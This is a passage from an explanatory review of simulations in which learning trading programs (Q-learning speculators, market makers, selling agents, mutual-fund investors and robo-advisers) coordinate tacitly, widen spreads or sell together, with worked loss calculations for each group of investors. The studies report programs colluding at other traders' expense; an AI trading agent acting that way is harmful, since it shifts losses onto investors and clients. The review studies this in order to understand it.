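| σ_u (with ξ = 500) | Information-insensitive investors if speculators compete | In the simulation | Noise traders if speculators compete | In the simulation |
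|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −98 | −108 | About 0 | About 0 |
| 100 | −78 | −88 | −20 | −20 |
| 250 | +27 | +16 | −125 | −125 |

In each of these markets, information-insensitive investors bear the whole added loss of 10 or 11. When σ_u is 250, they still make money, but about 40% less than they would under competition. A regulator who looked only at total losses would wrongly conclude that coordination hurts noise traders in this market and leaves information-insensitive investors unharmed.

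The last row of the first table seems to be an exception, but its figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the model. A market with ξ = 5 and σ_u = 2 behaves almost exactly like one with ξ = 500 and σ_u = 200, except that every order and profit is a hundredth of the size. Noise traders should therefore lose about 0.80 of the speculators' 1.08 profit, and information-insensitive investors should lose the other 0.28. The same calculation reproduces the other three rows, so either the published split is wrong or the run used settings that the paper does not describe.

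If the calculation is right, the added loss of about 0.10 in this market also falls on information-insensitive investors. The market maker in these runs puts so little weight on accurate pricing (θ = 0.1) that even at ξ = 5 it sets almost the same price as if it ignored the information in the orders. The market would resemble Kyle's, where repricing passes the added loss on to noise traders, only if ξ were well below 0.3, so these four runs do not test that prediction.

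In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, a Bloomberg column, Brown (2025) objects to calling any of this collusion. He writes that colluding means having a secret agreement, with a connotation of wrongdoing, yet according to the paper's abstract there is no agreement, communication or intent. His objection to the word is partly justified. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour instead of intent, requiring that profits exceed the competitive level and that each trader could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. They concede that over-pruning might not count as collusion in the terminology of Calvano and colleagues.

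The claim in the column's title goes further, and comparison with the competitive benchmark partly answers it. Informed traders normally hold back to some extent, because large orders move the price against them. The benchmark already includes this caution, and information-insensitive investors lose 98 under it, compared with 108 in the simulated quiet market. So most of what speculators earn there reflects how markets work, but the remaining 10 does not, because each speculator could earn more in the current period by trading more. In the quiet market, the programs fail to do so only when they can observe the past price.

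### The real investors behind the roles

Dou and colleagues' information-insensitive investors include retail chart readers, pension funds, and the insurers and mutual funds that buy options or futures close to expiry and hold them as hedges. The noise traders include investors rebalancing a portfolio and people who trade on sentiment or rumours.

The same retail investor could fall into either losing group, so the first table doesn't split losses between retail and institutional investors. A person who sells because of a rumour is a noise trader, and one who sells because the price seems from a chart to have risen too far is an information-insensitive investor. Chart readers who follow trends don't fit the model, because they buy after the price has risen, which is the opposite of what the demand curve −ξ(p − v̄) describes. If there were only a few of them, they would gain slightly from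 coordination, because the price would stop further short of the asset's value.

An institution that hedges, such as a pension fund, may accept an average trading loss in return for lower risk, much as a homeowner does with fire insurance. Coordination makes this protection more expensive on average, but the simulations do not measure what the protection is worth to the institution.

The model does not include index funds, but a fund that trades like a noise trader would bear almost none of the added loss in these simulations. This result depends on the assumption that information-insensitive investors are numerous enough to fix λ, so it may not hold in markets where they are scarce.

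Dou and colleagues cite, as outside support, a 2024 working paper by Chen, Peng and Zhou, which found that AI-driven strategies profit mainly from the sentiment of retail investors who use technical analysis. That finding is about total profits and would hold even if the AI-driven strategies competed fiercely.

### More than two speculators

Coordination weakens as more speculators join. Dou and colleagues varied the number from two to nine. The index fell over that whole range in noisy markets, but only from four speculators onwards in quiet ones.

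The added loss can stay the same or grow even when the index is lower, because extra speculators also increase competition, which gives coordination more to undo. The next table applies the model's formulas to the quiet market with ξ = 500, where information-insensitive investors bear the whole loss.

| Speculators | Loss if they compete | Loss to a full cartel | Most that coordination can add | Index that adds as much as two speculators at 0.75 |
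|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 110 | 12 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 82 | 110 | 27 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 61 | 110 | 49 | 0.19 |
| 9 | 40 | 110 | 70 | 0.13 |

Nine speculators with an index of 0.13 would thus cost other investors the same extra amount as two speculators with an index of 0.75. Information-insensitive investors would still lose less in total to the nine, about 49 instead of 107. More trading firms can therefore reduce investors' total loss while increasing the share caused by coordination.

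Other simulations gave different results for large numbers of agents. Pastushkov (2024), in *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents*, describes earlier simulations by Cartea and colleagues of dealers that learn to set prices. Prices became fully competitive with five or more dealers. Coordination also seemed to require that the dealers use the same learning method and start learning at the same time. Cartea and colleagues concluded that coordination was very unlikely in real financial markets.

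Pastushkov found that non-competitive pricing often arose even in a simulation with 100 traders. His traders use a simpler method than Q-learning, with no memory of past situations. Each decides whether to pay for information about the asset's next payoff and what share of its wealth to invest, from 1% to 100%. The supply of the asset is fixed, as if someone who needed cash were selling it at any price. If the buyers invest less, the price falls and the seller receives less.

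The seller in that market is effectively a noise trader, and it bears the loss because no market maker or price-sensitive investor steps in to buy when the price is low. The disagreement over numbers may therefore stem as much from the structure of the market as from the number of traders. The disagreement also means that the results of Dou and colleagues for two to nine speculators can't safely be extended to markets with dozens.

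### Slow learning and simple programs

Yang asked whether anyone trains a trading program for as long as the simulations do. If each period were the life of an option that expires daily, the shortest run, at 20 million periods, would take nearly 80,000 years. If each period lasted one second, the shortest run would take over three years of trading and the longest about 8,500. Market conditions would change many times in that time, and a program that explored with real money would lose a great deal of it.

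Dou and colleagues agree that learning from scratch in a live market is impractical, but reply that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets first, just as developers train self-driving cars in virtual environments. This answers the objection about time. However, the programs in the paper learn together, each adapting to the other over millions of periods. Two rival firms would train their programs separately, each against its own simulated opponents, and it isn't obvious that the finished programs would coordinate when they traded in the same market.

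In the Wharton interview, Goldstein says that similarity between algorithms helps coordination but is not necessary. Over-pruning should work better than price triggers when programs are trained separately, because a program that has learned to avoid aggressive orders will avoid them against any rival, while price triggers require both programs to treat the same price moves as normal.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that programs built on neural networks learned collusive strategies faster than Q-learning in some runs, though these programs were setting product prices, not trading. According to Pastushkov's summary, Hettich (2021) also found that neural networks speed up learning, but that coordination disappeared as the number of sellers rose towards ten. Long training times are therefore partly a feature of Q-learning and offer limited reassurance about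 more advanced programs.

A program more capable than Q-learning could presumably learn a price trigger too, since giving the simulated programs more information strengthened their coordination. Over-pruning seems less likely to persist in more capable programs, though Dou and colleagues argue that any method that favours actions with good past results will share the bias. In the example above, a firm that noticed its rival's excessive caution could earn about 11% more by placing the competitive order, and the rival would not punish it. Firms that compare strategies and replace weak ones would have a strong reason to find this out.

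Goldstein (2026), speaking at the European Central Bank's annual forum, defended experiments on programs as a way around the shortage of market data. He argued that they raise fewer doubts about realism than laboratory experiments on people. That is true to the extent that real firms use programs like the simulated ones. Dou and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and say that measuring the effect on real markets would require more advanced learning methods and simulated markets fitted to data. Goldstein also described newer simulations in which speculators plan ahead and coordinate on the path of prices.

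## Simulations of agents that buy, sell or withdraw together over time

The speculators in the previous section coordinated by placing smaller orders in response to the same news. Agents can also coordinate over time, for instance by buying together before other investors do. This is tacit coordination only if it raises the agents' joint profit. If acting alike leaves them all worse off, it is better called correlated error, and the agents' own clients are among the losers.

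### Pushing up a price for trend followers

Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes a project with Goldstein and Ji on speculator programs that, unlike those in their earlier simulations, plan ahead by anticipating how today's trades will change later prices. Goldstein calls this method coupled Q-learning in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*.

The simulated market includes positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after prices fall, and arbitrageurs, who can trade against mispricing only on a limited scale. Without that limit, arbitrageurs would sell as soon as the price rose above the asset's value, and no bubble could grow.

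When good news arrives, the programs acting as speculators buy together and push the price above the asset's new value. The rise attracts positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and the programs profit by selling to them before the price comes back down. The programs can also push a price too low and profit from the recovery. They learn these strategies when feedback trading is strong.

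An example much simpler than the project's own model shows where the money goes. A share is worth $100, and everyone who trades in a period gets the same price. Arbitrageurs supply whatever shares the others want, but the price rises by 10 cents for every 100 shares they have sold. Speculators A and B buy 500 shares each, which takes the price to $101. In the next period, positive-feedback investors buy 1,500 shares for each dollar of that rise. A and B sell them 1,000 shares, arbitrageurs supply the other 500, and the price reaches $101.50 before falling back to $100.

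| Gain or loss | Only A takes part | A and B both take part |
|---|---|---|
| Speculators | +$125 | +$500 |
| Arbitrageurs | +$438 | +$1,750 |
| Positive-feedback investors | −$563 | −$2,250 |

Doubling the speculators' purchases quadruples the positive-feedback investors' loss, because these investors buy twice as many shares and overpay by twice as much on each. They lose four and a half times what the speculators earn, so measuring the harm by the speculators' profit would greatly understate it. Arbitrageurs collect the rest of the loss if they can wait for the price to fall, but an arbitrageur that sold at $101 and had to buy back at $101.50 would lose money too.

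Whether the scheme is profitable depends on the limit on arbitrage. If arbitrageurs could trade on twice the scale, 100 shares would move the price by only 5 cents. A and B would then buy at $100.50, sell at about $100.38, and lose $125 between them.

Goldstein identifies the losers in the simulations as price followers, or momentum traders, but does not say how much they lose. Some of that loss could occur without coordination. As *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) notes, De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed that rational speculators may amplify positive-feedback trading, and the speculators in their model compete with one another. Goldstein reports that the planning programs behave differently from competing speculators, so coordination adds something, but its share of the loss is unknown.

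Coordination of this kind should be harder to sustain than holding back. Once a large bubble has formed, each speculator wants to sell before the others do, so none wants to follow the original plan. If one speculator breaks the plan early and no large bubble forms, the others have few ways to punish it. Dou reports that the programs still learn to coordinate, using a more elaborate version of the price triggers described earlier.

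Trend followers gained slightly when speculators held back on news, but here they lose money. An index fund can lose too if savers add money after prices rise, because the fund then buys on their behalf. A fund whose purchases are unrelated to recent price moves overpays in some bubbles and underpays in others, so the average effect on it should be small.

### Taking turns to sell, or selling at the same pace

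Two large sellers can also save money by not racing each other to sell. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (Lillo and Macrì, 2026) simulated two programs that each had to sell 100 shares, initially priced at $10, in ten steps. Every share either program sold lowered the price by 0.1 cents for the rest of the session. Each share a program sold in a step also reduced the amount it received per share in that step by 0.2 cents, so selling quickly brought a lower price.

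Each program gets a better price by selling before the other has pushed the price down, so in equilibrium both sell too much at the start. Their combined proceeds would be highest if each sold ten shares in every step. The table applies the model's price rules to three selling schedules. A program's cost is how far its proceeds fall short of $1,000.

| Schedule for both programs | Sold in first step | Sold in last step | Cost to each |
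|---|---|---|---|
| Joint optimum | 10 | 10 | $11.00 |
| Equilibrium formula used in the paper | 19 | 4 | $11.22 |
| Equilibrium solved directly for ten steps | 34 | 1 | $12.07 |

The two equilibria differ because Lillo and Macrì take theirs from a continuous-time model. Full coordination therefore saves each program between 22 cents and $1.07, depending on which equilibrium it is compared with.

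The programs used neural networks instead of the tables in basic Q-learning. Each received the time, the last price and the number of shares it had left, but no data on its rival's orders. Lillo and Macrì trained 20 pairs at each of three noise levels, for 5,000 sessions per pair, and tested each pair over another 2,500. With almost no noise, most pairs had average costs between the paper's equilibrium and the joint optimum. With more noise, only about half did. In most of the others, one program sold faster and had lower costs than its rival. In those cases, the slower program's client would bear the higher cost.

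The lower costs persisted when the researchers changed the noise level between training and testing. But they did not run a forced-deviation test, so they do not call the result collusion in the sense of reward and punishment. When they fixed one program on the equilibrium schedule, the other learned that schedule too.

Lillo and Macrì suggest that other traders may bear the cost, because slower selling means the price takes longer to reflect information. They do not measure this loss, but their model allows a partial check. Both programs always sell all their shares, so the price ends at $9.80 on average whatever the schedule. Any saving for the programs must therefore come from the buyers of those 200 shares, who pay between 44 cents and $2.14 more in total if the programs fully coordinate.

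Those buyers would mostly be market makers and patient investors, and they may not be worse off overall. Part of the discount pays them for taking on large orders quickly, and when selling is steadier, they have less to buy at once.

Some of the other people trading during the session gain and others lose. Halfway through, the price is $9.90 under the joint optimum and about $9.86 under the paper's equilibrium, so under the joint optimum buyers at that moment pay about 4 cents more and sellers receive about 4 cents more. An investor whose trades were unrelated to the programs would lose nothing on average.

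The argument about information also depends on why the programs are selling. Slower selling keeps the price too high for longer if the programs' owners have bad news about the company, but keeps it closer to what the share is worth if the owner is, for example, a pension fund that needs cash. The programs in the simulations have orders to fill and no news, so the simulations offer little support for the claim that prices become less informative.

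Brokers and fund managers often sell on behalf of others. If they pass on the saving, this kind of coordination could benefit pension savers and mutual fund investors at the expense of professional traders.

### Leaving a mutual fund too early

Investors can also harm one another by withdrawing money. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) simulated a mutual fund with 50 investors, each holding one share. Thirty were programs that could either take $1 immediately or stay, and the other 20 always stayed. The fund had to sell assets worth $1.25 to pay out each dollar, and it did not charge the extra 25 cents to those who left.

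If W investors leave, each one who stays later receives

(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × $2θ

where θ measures the strength of the economy on a scale from 0 to 1. When nobody leaves, the fraction equals 1. When all 30 programs leave, it falls to 0.625, so the remaining investors lose more than a third of their payout.

Leaving is the best choice for every program when θ is below 0.5. Above about 0.76, a program does better by staying even if the other 29 leave. Between those values, the best choice depends on what the others do, and all 30 programs would be better off if everyone stayed.

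Anand and colleagues trained Q-learning programs for 500,000 episodes in each of 25 independent runs. In every run, all the programs left when θ was below about 0.558 and all stayed when it was above. An investor who expected each of the others to decide by coin toss would choose the same cutoff. When θ is between 0.5 and 0.558, the programs therefore all leave, though each would do better if all stayed. The payoffs at θ = 0.55 are as follows.

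| | Everyone stays | All 30 programs leave | Loss per investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each program | $1.10 | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Each of the other 20 investors | $1.10 | $0.69 | $0.41 |

The 20 investors who never leave bear 73% of the total loss of $11.25. The buyers may gain what the fund's investors lose if the fund sold ordinary securities, but the value may disappear if the fund had to end a project early.

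The programs did much worse when the fund could default. With probability θ, those who stay share in a return of $2 per unit invested, and otherwise they receive nothing. The average payoff is the same as before, so investors who care only about averages should behave the same way. The Q-learning programs instead left even when the economy was strong. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the hot stove effect, in which a learner avoids an action after bad experiences and so never discovers that it is usually safe.

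The programs' learning rule shows how this could happen. Suppose θ is 0.8 and every program correctly estimates the value of staying at $1.60. With a learning rate of 0.1, each default cuts that estimate by a tenth. Five defaults in a row bring it down to 94 cents, below the certain dollar from leaving. The chance that any five tries all end in default is only about 1 in 3,000, but training includes a great many tries. A default also hits every program that stayed, so their estimates fall together.

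Recovery is then difficult. A program that tries staying after the other 29 have left receives only $1.31 when the fund pays, because it shares the costs of their sales. Even that good result raises its estimate of the value of staying to only 98 cents, so it goes back to leaving.

Over-pruning bias is a similar habit, but it raised the speculators' profits, while here the programs' caution costs them money. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the "win-win" of algorithmic collusion with the "lose-lose" outcome in its fund.

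They also replaced the Q-learning programs with copies of DeepSeek's R1, a language model that reasons in text before it answers. Without default risk, all the copies left when θ was below 0.5, and all stayed when it was above the upper threshold. In between, some left and others stayed, because they formed different expectations of one another despite having identical instructions. Default risk did not change their behaviour, since they calculated the average payoff. Giving each copy its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ made their choices more alike.

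The comparison is somewhat unfair to Q-learning because the language models received the payoff formula in their instructions, while the Q-learning programs had to learn from results. Some of the difference may therefore reflect what the agents knew rather than how they reasoned.

Losses also occur when some programs leave and others stay. At θ = 0.55, staying pays less than a dollar once 14 other programs leave. Language models that stay because they expect the others to stay then share the sale costs with the 20 investors who never leave.

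### Automated advisers that sell in a crash

Many savers may soon use programs that manage a whole portfolio for them. Kohli (2026) modelled such programs in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, using data from 20 large American shares between 1990 and 2022. The simulated programs follow rules, but Kohli based the similarity of their opinions on measurements of real language models. In the main runs, the programs manage 5% of the market.

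Each program checks its client's risk every day. Half the programs reduce their shareholdings when prices become more volatile. About 30% halve a client's exposure after a 15% loss. They all receive the same market data and trade immediately, so many sell at the same time.

Kohli finds that in the worst 1% of five-day periods, this selling pushes the market down by more than 0.62% when the programs manage 1% of the market, 1.41% when they manage 5%, and 2.16% when they manage 15%. The 1.41% figure is about 1.8 times as large as the one for automated advisers that have the same opinions but review clients once a month on staggered dates, though the margin of error is wide.

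Using different AI models would not solve the problem in these simulations. Dividing clients equally among ten providers changed the measure by 0.2%, well within the margin of error, while giving clients different risk settings reduced it by 52%. An adviser that prefers one share to another usually sells one to buy the other, so shared opinions mainly affect individual shares, but risk rules move money out of the whole market.

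Concentration matters more when one provider makes a mistake. Kohli gave one provider's programs a false pessimistic signal for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients, but by only 0.19% when it served 10%.

Clients bear some of the cost of selling together. A client that sells $10,000 of shares at a price 1.41% lower than it would otherwise have been loses $141, and the buyer gains that amount when the price recovers. In Kohli's simulations, clients pay half of each day's price impact on what they trade.

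The gains from the tested remedies give a rough idea of how much it costs clients when agents trade together. Spreading each order over five days improved clients' risk-adjusted returns by 0.40 percentage points a year, or $400 on a $100,000 portfolio. It also reduced annual trading from about 100% of a portfolio to 60%, so part of the gain came from trading less.

A stronger remedy combined slower orders, varied risk settings and a cap on trading in stressed markets. It reduced the tail measure by 63% and improved clients' results by 0.36 points a year (margin of error 0.34). Under 14 alternative sets of assumptions, the effect on clients ranged from a loss of 1.03 points to a gain of 2.73, and no estimate was distinguishable from zero. Kohli therefore concludes that the remedy costs clients nothing measurable, which is a weaker claim than that synchronised selling costs them a lot.

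The model's simulated prices indicate who would be exposed to losses, although it does not track other investors' gains and losses. Kohli replayed past crashes with the programs managing 10% of the market. In the 2020 crash, they pushed prices as much as 9% below where they would otherwise have been. A retiree who had to sell shares when the gap was widest would have received 9% less, while an investor with cash could have bought them at that discount. Someone who held their shares throughout would have had no lasting loss.

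The programs deepened the 2020 decline by 8.6 percentage points, but in the 2008 replay the market's lowest point was slightly higher with them than without them. They sold early in that longer decline and had begun buying again before the bottom.

### When one agent's error is another's profit

A regulator looking for unusually high profits would miss the early withdrawals and synchronised sales. Firms have more reason to correct these errors than to end a profitable arrangement, but a firm cannot always correct them alone. At θ = 0.55, a program that stays in the mutual fund while the other 29 leave receives only 72 cents, so leaving is its best choice. At θ = 0.8, it would average $1.05 by staying and could profit from correcting its mistake.

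Other traders may also profit from correlated errors. If an adviser's risk rule is to sell after prices fall, its clients become positive-feedback investors, the group that speculators who plan ahead exploit. Kohli cites evidence that language models' return forecasts extrapolate recent returns about three times as strongly as people's, which could have the same effect. Kohli acknowledges that traders who anticipate the programs' sales might soften the effect of those sales or sell first.

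The response in Kohli's simulations looks too weak to make selling first reliably profitable. Even when the programs managed 20% of the market, all followed risk rules, and price impact rose in proportion to their orders, a 1% fall led them to sell enough to lower prices by about another 0.06%. By contrast, in the earlier example of A and B, a $1 rise led to purchases that added another $1.50. On an ordinary day, trading costs would probably use up the speculators' profit. But 0.06% is an average, and the response could be much stronger on days when many clients are close to their loss limits.

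## Simulations of market makers that learn to quote wide spreads

In the simulations so far, learning programs traded at prices that someone else set. When programs post the prices themselves, any lack of competition between them costs liquidity takers money. Most researchers who have simulated such market makers find wider spreads than competition would produce, but they disagree about whether to call this collusion.

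### A price war that stops early

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) placed two Q-learning programs as market makers in a market like Glosten and Milgrom's. The asset turns out to be worth 4 or 0, with equal odds. Clients arrive one at a time to buy one unit each. A client's valuation is the asset's value plus a private amount, positive or negative, with a standard deviation of 5. For example, someone who needs the asset as a hedge values it at more than it will pay. Each program posts a price, and the client buys at the lower one if it does not exceed the client's valuation. If the prices are equal, the programs share the sale. Clients buy more often when the asset is worth 4, which exposes the market makers to adverse selection.

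Competition would bring the price to $2.68, the asset's average value of $2 plus 68 cents for adverse selection. The programs choose from 139 prices between $1.10 and $14.90, and each sees only its own profit. Over 1,000 runs of a million clients each, the final price averaged $4.97 and was above $2.68 in every run.

At these prices, either program could earn more by undercutting the other. If both charge $5, each earns an average of 30 cents per client. A program that charged $4.90 would win every sale and earn an average of 59 cents. Enforced collusion cannot explain why neither program undercuts, because they have no access to past prices and so cannot base their quotes on what a rival did.

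Colliard and colleagues attribute the wide spreads to noise in the programs' profits. At a price of $4.90, about 70% of clients buy nothing, 21% buy when the asset is worth $4, for a profit of 90 cents, and 8% buy when it is worthless, for a profit of $4.90. The standard deviation of this profit is $1.34, more than four times the 29-cent gain from undercutting. Distinguishing that gain from luck at the usual threshold of two standard errors takes about 85 tries. Random exploration gives a program about 90 tries at each price.

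The gain from undercutting gets harder to detect as prices fall. If both programs charge $3.10, a program that moves to $3.00 gains only about 4 cents per client, while the standard deviation is still $1.23. Detecting that gain would take more than 3,000 tries, but with a learning rate of 0.01, the same as the speculators', an estimate effectively reflects only about 200 tries. The programs therefore undercut each other while the gains are large and stop well before the price is competitive.

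The slides for *Algorithmic Pricing in Securities Markets*, a talk on the same work by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), follow one program through four clients. Its rival always charges $3.10, and the program can charge $3.10 or $3.00. It happens to sell at $3.10 when the asset is worthless and at $3.00 when the asset is worth $4. After the fourth client, it estimates a profit of 78 cents from the higher price and 25 cents from the lower one, although the lower price is actually more profitable. The example uses a learning rate of 0.5, which exaggerates the effect of a few sales, but the error is of the same kind.

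A rival that is also learning makes learning harder. With one program's price fixed at $5, the other's average price reached $4.90 after about 46,000 clients, and $4.90 was its most common final price.

The result also depends on the menu of prices. Two programs that picked prices at random would produce an average best price of about $5.68, so learning moved the price only about a quarter of the way from there to the competitive level. Colliard and colleagues found much more competitive prices when they kept the exploration rate at or above a set minimum.

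### Why better-informed clients can face a smaller markup

To isolate the effect of adverse selection, Colliard and colleagues ran a second market in which clients had the same range of valuations, but unrelated to the asset's actual value. At any given price, clients were as likely to buy in this market as in the first, so the only difference was whether their purchases carried information about the asset's value.

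The programs charged more when clients were informed, as they should, but the increase was smaller than the cost of adverse selection. Their profit per sale was therefore lower with informed clients than without them. In the standard theory, competition keeps profit per sale at zero in both cases.

The researchers again point to noise. At $4.90, an uninformed client is as likely to buy a worthless asset as a valuable one, so the market maker earns $4.90 from about 15% of clients instead of 8%. The standard deviation of profit rises from $1.34 to $1.71, which makes the average harder to learn.

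This explanation is incomplete. Undercutting a rival at $5 also gains more when clients are uninformed, 42 cents instead of 29. Colliard and colleagues acknowledge this opposing effect but infer that the noise matters more. At that price, however, the gain is about 25% of the standard deviation with uninformed clients and 22% with informed ones, so undercutting should be slightly easier to learn without adverse selection. The smaller markup appears at every level of noise they tried, but its cause is less certain.

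If the pattern carries over to real markets, learned markups would be largest in risky assets that few traders have private information about. Investors in those assets would pay less for adverse selection and more for weak competition, so a narrow spread would be poor evidence that market makers were competing.

### Paying more after bad news or a busy spell

Learned prices rise more easily than they fall. After training the programs, Colliard and colleagues widened the gap between the asset's two possible values from $4 to $7 for 1,000 clients, which raised the cost of adverse selection. Within a few hundred clients, the programs' average price rose from about $3 to almost $4 above the asset's mean value. When they narrowed the gap to $1 instead, the price did not change.

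Customers pay for an increase in risk almost at once but do not benefit when risk falls, because a program abandons a price only when its profit estimate for that price falls below its estimate for another. An increase in risk reduces profits and lowers the estimate, so the program soon tries another price. When risk falls, profits rise and the estimate goes up, which makes the program even more likely to keep charging the same price.

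In another version, two clients arrive one after the other before anyone learns what the asset is worth. If the first client buys, the second should pay more, because the purchase suggests the asset is worth more. Competition would raise the price from $2.80 to $3.40. The programs raised it from $4.80 to $5.80, so the markup grew from $2.00 to $2.40. If the first client did not buy, the competitive price fell but the programs' price hardly moved. The programs had fewer chances to learn what to charge the second client because they had to learn a separate price for each outcome.

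The spread narrowed gradually as the number of market makers rose from two to ten. In the standard theory, two are enough to bring it down to the competitive level. When more programs share each sale, a program gains more by undercutting the others, so it learns to do so sooner.

### Learners that choose partly at random

Han (2021), in *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers*, also studied programs that remember nothing about their rivals. Each program quotes a distance from the market's reference price, and customers trade at the best quote. In the main example, two programs choose from ten distances between 0.1 and 1.0. The chance that an order arrives falls from 100% if both quote 0.1 to 37% if both quote 1.0. The only equilibrium is for both to quote 0.1, but the programs quoted 0.3 most often, in about 17% of periods, and quoted 0.1 in only 9%.

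Much of this comes from how the programs choose quotes. They choose at random, giving quotes with higher estimates a higher probability, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly they favour those quotes. Calculated from Han's probabilities, the best quote available to customers averages about 0.32. It would average 0.39 if the two programs ignored their estimates, so learning makes only a modest difference at this temperature. In a smaller game with four possible quotes on each side, cutting the temperature from 0.1 to 0.01 led the programs to choose the narrowest pair more than 99% of the time.

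Han also tested whether memory matters, using the smaller game and the low temperature. At most two orders could arrive in a period.

| | Orders per period | Profit per program |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that ignore the future | 2.00 | 0.100 |
| Programs that value the future, no memory | 1.35 | 0.093 |
| Programs that value the future and see past quotes | 1.30 | 0.112 |

Most of the fall in orders, which reflects wider quotes, occurred even when the programs had no memory, so punishment cannot be the reason for that part. A likely explanation is Colliard and colleagues' finding that giving weight to future profits slows learning even when a program cannot react to the past. Programs without memory earned slightly less from the wider quotes than they would have from the narrowest ones, so both customers and market makers lost. Only the programs with memory gained. The results varied widely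 from period to period, and Han has no proof for the case with memory.

Han also concludes that adding market makers is not an effective remedy, but this needs a qualification because customers trade at the best quote. Han proves that each program may go on quoting wide spreads even when the number of programs is unlimited. In a large group, though, at least one program will usually post the narrowest quote. If 20 programs chose at random among ten quotes, at least one would pick the narrowest 88% of the time, and with 50 programs, over 99% of the time. Customers would then pay close to the competitive price, even though the individual programs would look uncompetitive.

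Market makers that use neural networks can also learn to quote wide spreads, as can simpler programs that keep a table of estimates. In *Dynamics of market making algorithms in dealer markets* (Cont and Xiong, 2023), neural-network dealers shared no information and affected one another only through market prices, yet their spreads ended up strictly above the competitive equilibrium. According to Colliard and colleagues, dealers in this model take the cost of holding inventory into account but face no adverse selection, so the wide spreads cannot be a defense against informed traders. Cont and Xiong call the outcome tacit collusion, which they define by comparison with the quotes that would be best for the dealers as a group.

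### How the tick size changes what programs learn

Exchanges set a tick size, the smallest allowed difference between two prices, which determines how much a market maker must give up to undercut a rival. In Han's extreme example, only two quotes are possible, 0.1 and 0.8, and an order always arrives. Two programs that both quote 0.8 earn 0.4 each. Either could take the whole order by quoting 0.1, but would then earn only 0.1. Because undercutting lowers a program's profit immediately, no threat of punishment is needed to prevent it.

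*Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, by Cartea, Chang and Penalva, examines the tick size more generally. Its market makers sell an asset and choose a markup, the amount they charge above the asset's value. The markup cannot exceed 2, because less efficient firms would sell at that level. The lower offer usually wins the sale, but random delays sometimes allow the higher one to win. The next table uses the paper's formulas for two market makers, in a case where an offer that is lower by 1 wins 88% of the time. If any price were possible, competition would lead both to set a markup of 1.

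| Tick size | Prices at which neither market maker gains by moving |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 or 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 or 1.1 |

A large tick can double what customers pay above the asset's value, even if nobody makes a mistake. Where two prices are stable, the programs' starting points determine which one they reach. With a tick of 1, two simple learning methods reached the lower price from about 76% of starting points and the higher price from the rest, so customers would pay an average of 1.24 above the asset's value. Cutting the tick from 2 to 1 would save them 0.76 per unit, and any further cut could save at most another 0.24.

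Basic Q-learning did worse than these methods. It often led to prices above the highest stable price, or left one program stuck with an offer that earned less than its rival's. In the second case, the stuck program's owner shares the cost with customers.

Colliard and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. When they cut the tick from $1 to 10 cents, the average spread rose, and it fell only slightly with still smaller ticks. A smaller tick allows more prices, so with the same amount of exploration the program tries each price fewer times. When they increased exploration to keep the number of tries per price constant, smaller ticks narrowed the spread.

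The two studies are compatible. Cartea and colleagues look mainly at how programs behave once they have finished learning, and they too find that learning slows as the tick shrinks. A regulator who made the tick smaller could therefore see spreads widen if firms left their programs' settings alone. This risk arises when programs learn about each price separately, so it should be smaller for those that can generalise from one price to the next.

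### Avoiding losses instead of competing

The main challenge to reading wide spreads as collusion comes from *Q-Learning and Algorithmic Market Making* (Guarino, Jehiel and Symons-Hicks, 2025). In its simulated market, an asset is worth $102 or $98 with equal odds. Three in ten traders know which, and the others buy or sell at random, whatever the price. Competing market makers would sell at $100.60 and buy at $99.40, but two Q-learning programs learned to sell at $102 and buy at $98. The lower of their two selling prices was exactly $102 in 964 of 1,000 runs and higher in the others.

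A market maker that sells at $102 cannot lose money, because the asset is never worth more. At any lower price it sometimes sells to an informed trader and takes a loss. Suppose a program estimates that selling at $101 earns 20 cents per period. With the study's learning rate of 0.1, two $1 losses in a row reduce that estimate to about −3 cents. Estimates for prices of $102 or more are never negative, so the program switches to one of those prices and, once it has stopped exploring, never returns to $101. Guarino and colleagues prove that without exploration the program eventually abandons every price that could produce a loss, however profitable that price is on average.

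Programs in this market price less competitively as they learn. At the start, when they choose prices at random, the lower of their two selling prices averages about $100.66, which is almost the competitive level. The set of prices available to them therefore cannot explain the final price of $102.

Guarino and colleagues also matched one program against a market maker that always sold at $101 and bought at $99. The program could have taken all the business by improving each price by 5 cents, and earned about 35 cents per period on average. Instead, it learned to quote wider prices than its rival and stopped trading. This is strong evidence against collusion in this setting, because collusion would have given the program a share of the profit, and it earned none.

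Slower learning and more exploration helped only a little. With a learning rate of 0.01, the average selling price was $101.76. When the programs kept exploring in at least a fifth of periods, it was $101.37.

Simple reasoning made much more difference. In a further version, the programs could see the best prices in the market and draw inferences from them. If a customer bought at $101, for example, a program also revised its estimates for lower selling prices, since the customer would have accepted those too. The average selling price fell to about $100.70, and a program facing the fixed $101 seller learned to undercut it. The program now learned about many prices from each trade, so a few unlucky sales no longer led it to rule out a good price.

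Guarino and colleagues prove that such programs reach the competitive price if their learning rate declines suitably and they give hypothetical profits more than half the weight of real ones. Commercial market makers already see market prices and know that buyers prefer lower ones, so this version is the more realistic of the two in that respect.

Loss avoidance explains only part of what Colliard and colleagues found. In their market, a price of $4 or more can never produce a loss, so loss avoidance could keep market makers from undercutting each other below $4. It cannot explain an average price of $4.97, because cutting the price from $5 to $4.90 carries no risk of loss. A better explanation for that average is that market makers have difficulty detecting a small gain when profits are noisy.

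### Whether wide learned spreads are collusion

The studies differ less in what they find than in what they allow the programs to know.

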